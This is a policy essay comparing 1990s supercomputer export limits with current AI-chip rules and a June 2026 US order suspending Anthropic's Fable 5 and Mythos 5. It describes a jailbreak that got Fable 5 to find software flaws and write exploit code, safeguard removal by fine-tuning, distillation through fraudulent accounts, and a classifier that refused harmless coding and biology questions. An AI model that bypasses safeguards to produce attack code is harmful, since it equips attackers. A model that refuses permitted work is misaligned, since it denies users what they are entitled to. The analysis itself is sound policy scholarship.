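Every AI test described here measures what a model can do, not whether a particular control would prevent harm. The FBI's case had the same weakness. Comey's five examples showed that phones hold valuable evidence, but not that police had lost a case because they lacked a key. To justify limiting a particular model, officials would need to show that an attacker could not simply use another one. They would also have to account for the harm to defenders. Security experts wrote in an open letter, cited by the EFF, that the June order kept the best models from people who use them to find and repair flaws.

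The San Bernardino case suggests asking what else officials have tried. When Anthropic publicly released a Mythos-class model in June, it added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If such safeguards work, they are a narrower remedy than barring whole groups of people from using a model, and a government that wants the power to do that should have evidence that the safeguards fail. The EFF similarly accepts that the risks of advanced AI may justify limited rules, provided these respond to real risks and burden the public no more than necessary.

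When officials publish a number, they should also publish the total it is part of and explain how they counted it. An outsider with access to the FBI's three databases could have found the duplicates quickly. The UK institute did better by publishing its own setup error, although other researchers would need access to the same models and network to repeat the result. Where publishing evidence would help attackers, as with biological tests, Congress could appoint a group with security clearances, like the National Research Council's 1996 committee, to judge whether the secret evidence supports the policy.

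Waiting for better evidence did fairly little harm in 1997, because the trend Freeh feared took almost 20 years to appear in the wiretap figures. With AI, waiting could do much more harm. In April 2026 the UK institute saw its small, weakly defended network fall for the first time, and by December it had reported that its hardest network fell in every completed run. An annual count would have missed most of that change. Congress could reasonably grant a narrow power based on such tests, before anyone has counted victims, if the power expired within a year or so unless officials justified it again with new results.

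## Export limits on hardware: the 1990s supercomputer rules and today's AI-chip rules

AI models improve faster than governments usually write rules, and export limits on hardware are especially likely to become outdated because they normally set a numerical threshold that ordinary computers eventually pass. The United States had this problem in the 1990s, when it required licences to export powerful computers as well as encryption. The computer rules are the closer precedent for limits on AI chips because they covered physical goods and sorted them by speed.

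### A limit that had to keep rising

Officials measured computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A higher figure meant more raw speed but not necessarily better performance on a particular job, as the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noted in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998).

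The main fear was nuclear weapons. A country that has data from past nuclear tests can use a powerful computer to simulate explosions, so it needs fewer new tests and can hide its progress. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, traced the limits from 1992, when any computer above 195 MTOPS needed a licence. At that time a few firms, almost all American, made the world's supercomputers. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers:

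| Tier | Examples | Rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | No licence needed |
| 2 | South America, South-East Asia, South Africa | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya | Exports essentially banned |

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 then rose five times in six years:

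| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (now also for military buyers) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase, or a doubling about every 15 months. Officials had to keep raising the limit because ordinary computers kept getting faster. Suppose ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months and officials set the limit at four times the speed of an ordinary machine. After 18 months an ordinary machine runs at half the limit, and after three years it reaches the limit. A limit of eight times the ordinary speed would last only 18 months longer. In general, if speeds double every *d* months, a limit set at *k* times the ordinary speed lasts *d* × log<sub>2</sub> *k* months.

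By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit. Lewis, the former Commerce official who opposes tight chip controls, recalled a 1999 commercial in which tanks surrounded a "dangerous" Mac.

Raising the limit kept desktop computers out of the licensing system, but computers below the new limit still had military uses. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, so a limit of 190,000 MTOPS could hardly stop anyone from doing similar work.

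### Linking machines below the limit

Buyers could link several slower machines into a cluster instead of waiting for faster ones. If officials set the limit at four times an ordinary machine's speed, a buyer can exceed it that same day by connecting eight ordinary machines. Even if network delays waste 40% of their combined speed, the cluster runs at 4.8 times the speed of one machine.

GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that researchers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the limit President Clinton had announced four months earlier. The report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had warned that ignoring clusters "leads to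 a false sense of security".

Clusters were imperfect substitutes for vendor-built supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of problems and move data between machines by hand. The limits may therefore have caused foreign laboratories some delay and extra work even after clusters exceeded the official performance limit.

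GAO did not want the government simply to drop the limits. It had criticised the 1996 relaxation for relying on a Stanford University study which concluded that exports of powerful computers could not be controlled. GAO found that the study lacked the evidence for that conclusion. American manufacturers reported losing no sales in tier 3 countries to foreign competitors, and GAO's 1998 testimony suggested that those countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else. Foreign competition had therefore not made the limits ineffective by 1998. After that, the limits weakened mostly because ordinary chips became faster and there were better ways of linking them.

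GAO also complained, in testimony in 2000, that the government had yet to state which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, GAO observed that the official justification focused on how widely such computers would be available. It concluded that the increase was "not adequately justified", according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*.

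Enforcement was also weak. A Russian weapons laboratory evaded the rules to get 16 IBM machines after the United States refused to let Russia buy computers for nuclear work. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved them to a commercial centre in the same town. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, but it was later returned. China allowed no inspections of exported computers until 1998, and in January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections.

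Congress responded in the annual defence bill passed in 1997, which required exporters to give the Commerce Department ten days' notice of a sale to a tier 3 country. Any of several departments could then object and force the company to apply for a licence. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* examined 938 exports proposed under this system. The law also made the limits hard to remove. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending them because no meaningful measure existed, but the 1997 law still required them. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

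The Wassenaar countries adopted a new measure of computer performance, "adjusted peak performance," in December 2005, and the United States followed in 2006. It counts additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions per second, with weights for different kinds of processor. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government's case for the new limit still did not fully meet the requirements of the 1997 law. The measure suited scientific simulations, which need very precise numbers, but AI models can use much shorter numbers, so a chip could be excellent for AI and still score poorly.

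### What the AI-chip rules measure

The October 2022 rule therefore used a different score. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the A100's connections to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its processing speed the same, and sold the result in China as the A800.

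In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. This was meant to stop companies from selling many small, efficient chips for buyers to link together. Officials had at least anticipated the problem that ruined MTOPS. The chips at issue since then compare as follows:

| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Treatment of sales to China |
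|---|---|---|
| A800 | 5,000 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence from that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Licences considered case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Effectively barred |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 limits. It was slow at calculation but had fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. This kind of notice, known as an "is-informed" letter, binds only the company that receives it, and officials can send one without publishing a rule or asking for comments. Nvidia then wrote off $4.5 billion. By August the government had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, although the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

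In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20, for a 25% share. The rule that followed in January 2026 let officials consider licences for chips scoring below 21,000. Chips scoring between 4,800 and 21,000 still need a licence, so the two figures are not equivalent limits. But the rise from one to the other in 39 months is a doubling about every 18 months, close to the pace of the MTOPS limits. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argued that the reversal showed what happens when officials never define the harm they want to prevent. Without an agreed test of danger, it said, the debate turned into a negotiation over industrial advantage. GAO had made much the same complaint about MTOPS.

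Country tiers also returned briefly in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule that gave allies easy access to AI chips, set quotas for most other countries and refused rivals. Within four months, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes a later interim final rule, a kind that can take effect before officials have considered public comments, which the Commerce Department issued in mid-November 2026 to close a loophole in the AI-chip controls. That account is unconfirmed and may come from a fictional scenario.

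### What gets through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, enough for seven clusters of 20,000. They worked from public reports of smuggling and their own assumptions about unreported deals, so the range is wide. The *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025.

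The amounts documented in prosecutions are smaller but firmer. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Trump announced the H200 decision the same day, so exports of one of the two chips would soon be legal with a licence. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. They alleged that the group had set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. These cases show how smugglers work, but the number of cases depends heavily on how hard officials look.

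Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives full of training data, to use about 300 rented servers containing Nvidia chips. The export rules mostly governed where chips went and put far fewer limits on remote use, so this arrangement could be lawful.

China makes AI chips of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export-control bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations estimated the combined computing power of Huawei's 2025 output at about 5% of Nvidia's and projected that the share would fall to 2% by 2027. Those forecasts rest on assumptions about Chinese factories that outsiders cannot easily check,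 and they leave out chips from abroad. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that TSMC may have made millions of restricted chips for Huawei despite the rules.

Chinese firms link weaker chips together, as buyers did in the MTOPS era. In 2025 Huawei offered a 384-chip system that had more total computing power than Nvidia's leading 72-chip system but used about four times as much electricity. The limit had made computing power more expensive but not unobtainable. Gupta and Reddie also noted that two leading Chinese models, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, were trained on chips that complied with the export rules. The DeepSeek example partly shows that the rule was badly drawn, since the H800 chips it was trained on, like the A800, had slower connections but full processing speed.

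On 3 December 2026 Huang, whom Nvidia had by then reinstated, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He gave no figure for the smuggling, but his admission is persuasive because he had a commercial reason to keep denying it. Nvidia had stopped selling H200 chips under licence, but it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

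### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act addresses the problem that troubled inspectors in the 1990s: officials lose track of hardware after it leaves the country. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone to a barred destination, as far as practicable with techniques that already work.

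The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to the department. Newsroom America listed building inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as possibilities, with the signals as the toughest. The choice matters because a company willing to smuggle chips will presumably also sign a false statement, whereas faking a location signal takes some technical skill.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, set out the bill's timetable and found it far too slow. Rehman, who disclaimed any legal expertise, compared the March text with the original bill of May 2025:

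| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year |
| Duty to report possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms after the study | Department must require suitable ones | Department may require them within 2 years |

If the March version became law in December 2026, the department could wait until December 2030 to require stronger mechanisms. Chips whose speed doubled every 18 months would be about six times as fast by then. Rehman also objected that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise ones, so a smuggler could move equipment before the inspectors arrived. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case, if prosecutors are right, suggest that inspectors would need to switch the machines on even during a surprise visit.

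The semiconductor industry's main objection was that the technology was unproven. That became harder to argue on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to adopt its own tracking tool. Nvidia also objected on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer cited the Clipper chip as a warning against building secret access or off switches into chips. That is a good argument against remote disabling, but the March text requires only a way to detect diversion. The text also lets the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wanted to make this record compulsory for the sake of future treaties, but a complete record would also be very useful to spies.

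Congressional leaders planned to attach the act and two related bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill, the same kind of law that had fixed the supercomputer limits in place. Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chip-making machines and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules. Beijing denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

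Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott's approval as the last one negotiators needed. Negotiators had still not released the final text on 4 December, so the deadlines in the March version could change. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. A Brookings scholar told the same programme that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted its military spending.

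### Do limits build up foreign rivals?

Lewis thinks controls like these mostly hurt the country that imposes them. He says American restrictions have created competitors in several industries. European firms developed their own satellite parts and advertised them as free of US export controls. Turkey could not buy American drones, so it built its own and became a major exporter. Limits on computer chips encouraged China to invest in chip production, in which it now ranks third in the world. He expects the AI-chip rules to strengthen China's industry and reduce American sales in the same way.

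His list shows that this can happen, but he chose the cases to illustrate failures and gives few figures. China had strong reasons to build a chip industry anyway. Its officials have also discouraged or blocked purchases of Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to allow, so looser American rules might not win the market back. GAO also found that American computer makers had lost no sales to foreign rivals in tier 3 countries, which doesn't fit the pattern, at least up to 1998.

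Lewis does mention one success, the limits on designs for military jet engine parts, which he attributes partly to a focus on manufacturing knowledge. Advanced chips have a similar bottleneck. A country can buy or smuggle finished chips and still be unable to manufacture them, because it needs machines that only ASML makes and years of experience using them. This is a reason to expect limits on chip-making equipment to work better than limits on chips.

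Defenders of hardware controls often cite CoCom, the group of Western governments that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Galeev and Sastry (Sastry also led the 2024 study that made the case for compute governance) judged that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although it leaked constantly. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools that made its submarines quieter. Lewis uses the same affair to argue against controls, saying the tighter American rules that followed drove American toolmakers out of business. But those firms had been losing ground to Japanese competitors for years, so the controls were at most part of the cause.

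The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing, but it is hard to say how much CoCom contributed to this. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, weapons plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all competing for the same IBM computer. Such poor allocation might have held the country back even without an embargo. They also warn that China is a harder target, because it can recruit foreign engineers, sells to world markets and controls minerals that chip makers need. CoCom had 17 members, whereas the United States must now persuade allies that earn a lot from China. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

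Vermeer offers a broader reason for optimism about governing hardware. He compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found physical things much easier to govern than software or knowledge. Nuclear technology is his best example. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, largely because governments monitor the materials.

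Four cases are weak support for this conclusion. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and partly because they differed from one another. Only nuclear technology was governed mostly by controlling physical things, and it also had few makers, enormous costs and a danger that almost everyone recognised. Any of these could explain the result. Genetic engineering is evidence against the conclusion, since scientists around the world observed a voluntary pause on certain experiments in the 1970s even though the methods were just knowledge.

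The supercomputer rules, which Vermeer did not include, are a useful fifth case. Computers are as physical as uranium, but the limits on them lost most of their effect within a decade because the parts became cheap and common. Being physical seems to make an object easier to control only while it is scarce, as the most advanced AI chips still are.

### How much delay a leaking limit can provide

Suppose that Chinese developers have a tenth as much compute as American ones, and that both totals double every six months, the growth rate that Sastry and colleagues found for the compute used to train notable models. The Chinese total would reach today's American level after about 3.3 doublings, or 20 months. If smuggling and foreign clouds then added as much compute as China's entire legal supply, the delay would shrink by one doubling to 14 months, about 70% of its original length.

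The gap between the best models is smaller than this, since estimates of China's lag in late 2026 ran from 90 days to a year. Better algorithms and lessons from published models can make up for missing chips. Some military uses also need so few chips that no plausible limit would prevent them. For example, Gupta and Reddie describe small models that Ukrainian forces run on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200.

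A shortage of chips probably matters more for how widely a country can use its models. A developer with a tenth of a rival's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of a similar model, even if it has matched the best American model or stolen the rival's weights. That limits how many customers it can serve, how many experiments it can run and how many automated hackers it can operate at once.

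Current evidence suggests that an export limit, even if partly evaded, could plausibly keep Chinese developers a few months behind in their best models and further behind in the number of copies they can run. The gap in copies could last several years if China's chip production stays as far behind as the 2025 forecasts expected, but it would shrink quickly if Chinese firms learned to build chipmaking machines like ASML's. The gap in model quality could close much sooner. Congress could plan for both outcomes by naming the uses of AI that each limit is meant to delay and giving the limit an expiry date, so that a future president who finds it useless could let it lapse without a new law.

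## Export limits on AI models: the 2025 weights rule and the June 2026 order

Limits on chips don't cover the models that American companies have already trained. Foreigners can use many of these models over the internet, and a spy or a business partner might obtain the weights. The US government has twice applied export law to the models themselves. It dropped a January 2025 rule on model weights before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals, then lifted the order 18 days later. Because the order applied suddenly to one company and not to its competitors, it is a small natural experiment.

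### The rule on closed weights

The January 2025 rule that set quotas for AI chips also put model weights under export control for the first time, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). It covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure President Biden had used in his 2023 order. JD Supra described the licence requirement as worldwide, but companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could send weights without a licence to any country not under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule also reached some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

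Open-weight models were exempt. An American company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in China, but not to publish them for anyone to download. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributed the exemption to the difficulty of containing a model after publication. The January 2000 encryption rules had made a similar exception for published source code.

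BIS (2025) made the rule effective on 13 January but gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that officials had been told not to enforce the rule but had not yet published a formal withdrawal, so it remained in the regulations. In June 2026 Reddie still described the control on weights as unenforced, so nobody knows whether it would have kept weights from anyone. Enforcing it would not have settled the dispute that June, because foreign users of Anthropic's models never received the weights.

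### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials.

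At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality.

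Lutnick justified the order by saying there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report published by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not give the facts behind that judgement. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

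David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, defended the order. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could also find them.

Anthropic later tested that last claim. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. The company had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the original report and could check the result. If it is right, the jailbreak gave foreign spies almost nothing they didn't already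 have.

The two sides also disagreed about what happened before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have given different answers or changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

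On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* cited a Reuters count of more than 100 companies and institutions. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Officials had effectively replaced a test of each person's nationality with a list of trusted employers. This is much easier for a company to apply, but it leaves out individuals and most small firms. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

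Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also flagged harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that some users found Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions as well. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had found the same flaws, so the change probably inconvenienced ordinary programmers more than it did attackers.

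Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic was already doing some of this. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another company would find it hard to apply that standard to its own model.

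### Is using a model an export?

The order was an "is-informed" letter, the same kind of private notice that had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in it. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

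Whether these powers were enough depends on what officials were trying to control. Rozenshtein distinguished three possibilities:

| What the order might control | Fit with export law | Foreigners affected |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good | Mainly Anthropic's own staff, since users never receive the file |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Arguable, because the law covers technical information needed to use controlled goods | Users who could get past the safeguards |
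| Any use of the running model | Doubtful | Every user |

Lutnick chose the broadest of these. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, however, the Commerce Department had said that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown noted that the opinions were still on the department's website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which suggests that many members thought the rules did not yet cover it. The military intelligence provision names particular countries, but the order also applied to users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Canada.

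On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised a further problem, asking whether the Commerce Department had completed the consultation and public notice that the law requires before officials control an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order, thought its legal basis at least plausible on its face. Later accounts of the letter make that basis look weaker.

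No judge decided the question. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules had ended in much the same way.

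### What the order cost

The order applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost the models too, much as export limits had left many Americans with weak encryption in the 1990s. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Legion said in its complaint, summarised in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), that the model was integral to building and running its product.

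Foreign employees of AI companies also lost access to the model, and Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might keep out some of the researchers who could fix its safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, claimed that it would lock out most engineers at American laboratories, because up to 70% of the technical staff at leading ones were born abroad. That overstates the effect, because many people born abroad have become citizens and the usual rule on deemed exports also exempts permanent residents. But even a much smaller share would include people a company cannot easily replace.

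Anthropic had no hearing before it had to comply. The department did not publish the order, so the public learned its wording from copies that reporters had seen. The four members of Congress asked three questions that a company could expect a building inspector to answer: when officials had first told Anthropic of their concern, whether the company had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to restore access.

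The government also treated companies unequally. It did not restrict GPT-5.5, even though Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws. The EFF contrasted the order with the voluntary testing that other developers faced. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, so it was reasonable to suspect retaliation. But Amazon's report did help trigger the order, and the government lifted the order within three weeks and soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. A security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) said that companies that "describe your product as a munition in every press release" should expect governments to believe them.

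Pressure for identity checks may last longer than the order did. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested that businesses find out which of their users were foreign nationals, including people who reach a model indirectly through office software that sends it requests automatically. HSF Kramer reported that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A rule that excludes foreign nationals means checking every user, because citizens have to prove their citizenship.

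Anthropic's decision to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days is a separate matter. The company made that a condition of using Fable before the government intervened, so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. Customers gave up some privacy for these safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had a real downside with customers.

### A switch and a copy

Anthropic could obey within hours because Fable 5 is a hosted model. The weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and customers send their queries to those servers. Customers have no copy of the model to run if Anthropic cuts off access.

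Users can run a downloaded model offline, by contrast, and their copies still work if the developer deletes the original and revokes every account. Legal controls are also weaker. Stout (2026) explains in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that freely published software generally falls outside the export regulations, and that even putting a Chinese developer on the US trade blacklist would not stop an American from downloading its model.

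Publishing a model's weights also removes the safeguards that depend on a host, such as keeping 30 days of records or noticing that a user is planning an attack. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cited the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's built-in restrictions within minutes. Gomes argued that limits on access push people towards unsupervised models if the limits leave them no supervised alternative. A control on hosted models therefore has its greatest effect on the users a company can already watch.

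Alternatives appeared within days. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it promoted as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as having no export-control risk.

Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that none of this was a coincidence. They may be right about the advertising, but large models take a long time to train, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before the order. They also reported that Chinese open-weight models handled about 61% of traffic to the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, up from under 2% in late 2024. Most of that growth presumably came before June, and low prices would explain much of it. According to CEPA's *AI Confusion*, Kimi K3, which the Chinese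 company Moonshot announced on 16 July, cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Eighteen days is too short to show whether many customers left American companies for good. Nobody knows what would have happened in June without the order, so it is unclear whether the order prevented an attack. One company's experience is also weak evidence about how a control that officials had planned and announced would work. The clearest result, though narrow, is that a nationality rule becomes a total ban when the company cannot check nationality.

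How much such a ban achieves depends on how far downloadable models lag behind hosted ones. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 a week after its announcement. Woodward and Rogoyski gave their results:

| Test of hacking ability | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in browser software turned into full attacks, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
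| Complete takeovers of that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

These gaps are large, but the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary attacker would have to get past. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 was closer to the closed models in general ability. Stout quoted a judgement that it was "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026, which would put it roughly half a year behind, in line with other estimates of China's lag.

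The supply of free Chinese models might not last. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reported that Beijing appeared to be considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Beijing could stop future releases but could not recall models that people had already downloaded.

A developer can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without getting its weights, by collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. This is called distillation. On 22 July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable on an industrial scale to build K3. But the public had been able to use Fable for only about two and a half weeks in total, before and after the ban, when Moonshot announced K3. Distillation might have improved K3 late in its training, but it can hardly explain the whole model.

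Anthropic had reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anyone willing to open a fraudulent account would also lie about nationality, so a nationality rule would probably stop honest foreign customers first, unless Anthropic checked documents and became good at spotting forgeries.

### Review by request, or by law

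Ten days before the export order, President Trump had set up a milder system. His executive order of 2 June invited developers to let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release, mainly to assess their hacking ability. HSF Kramer noted that the 2 June order expressly created no licensing requirement and that officials had not published the standards by late June.

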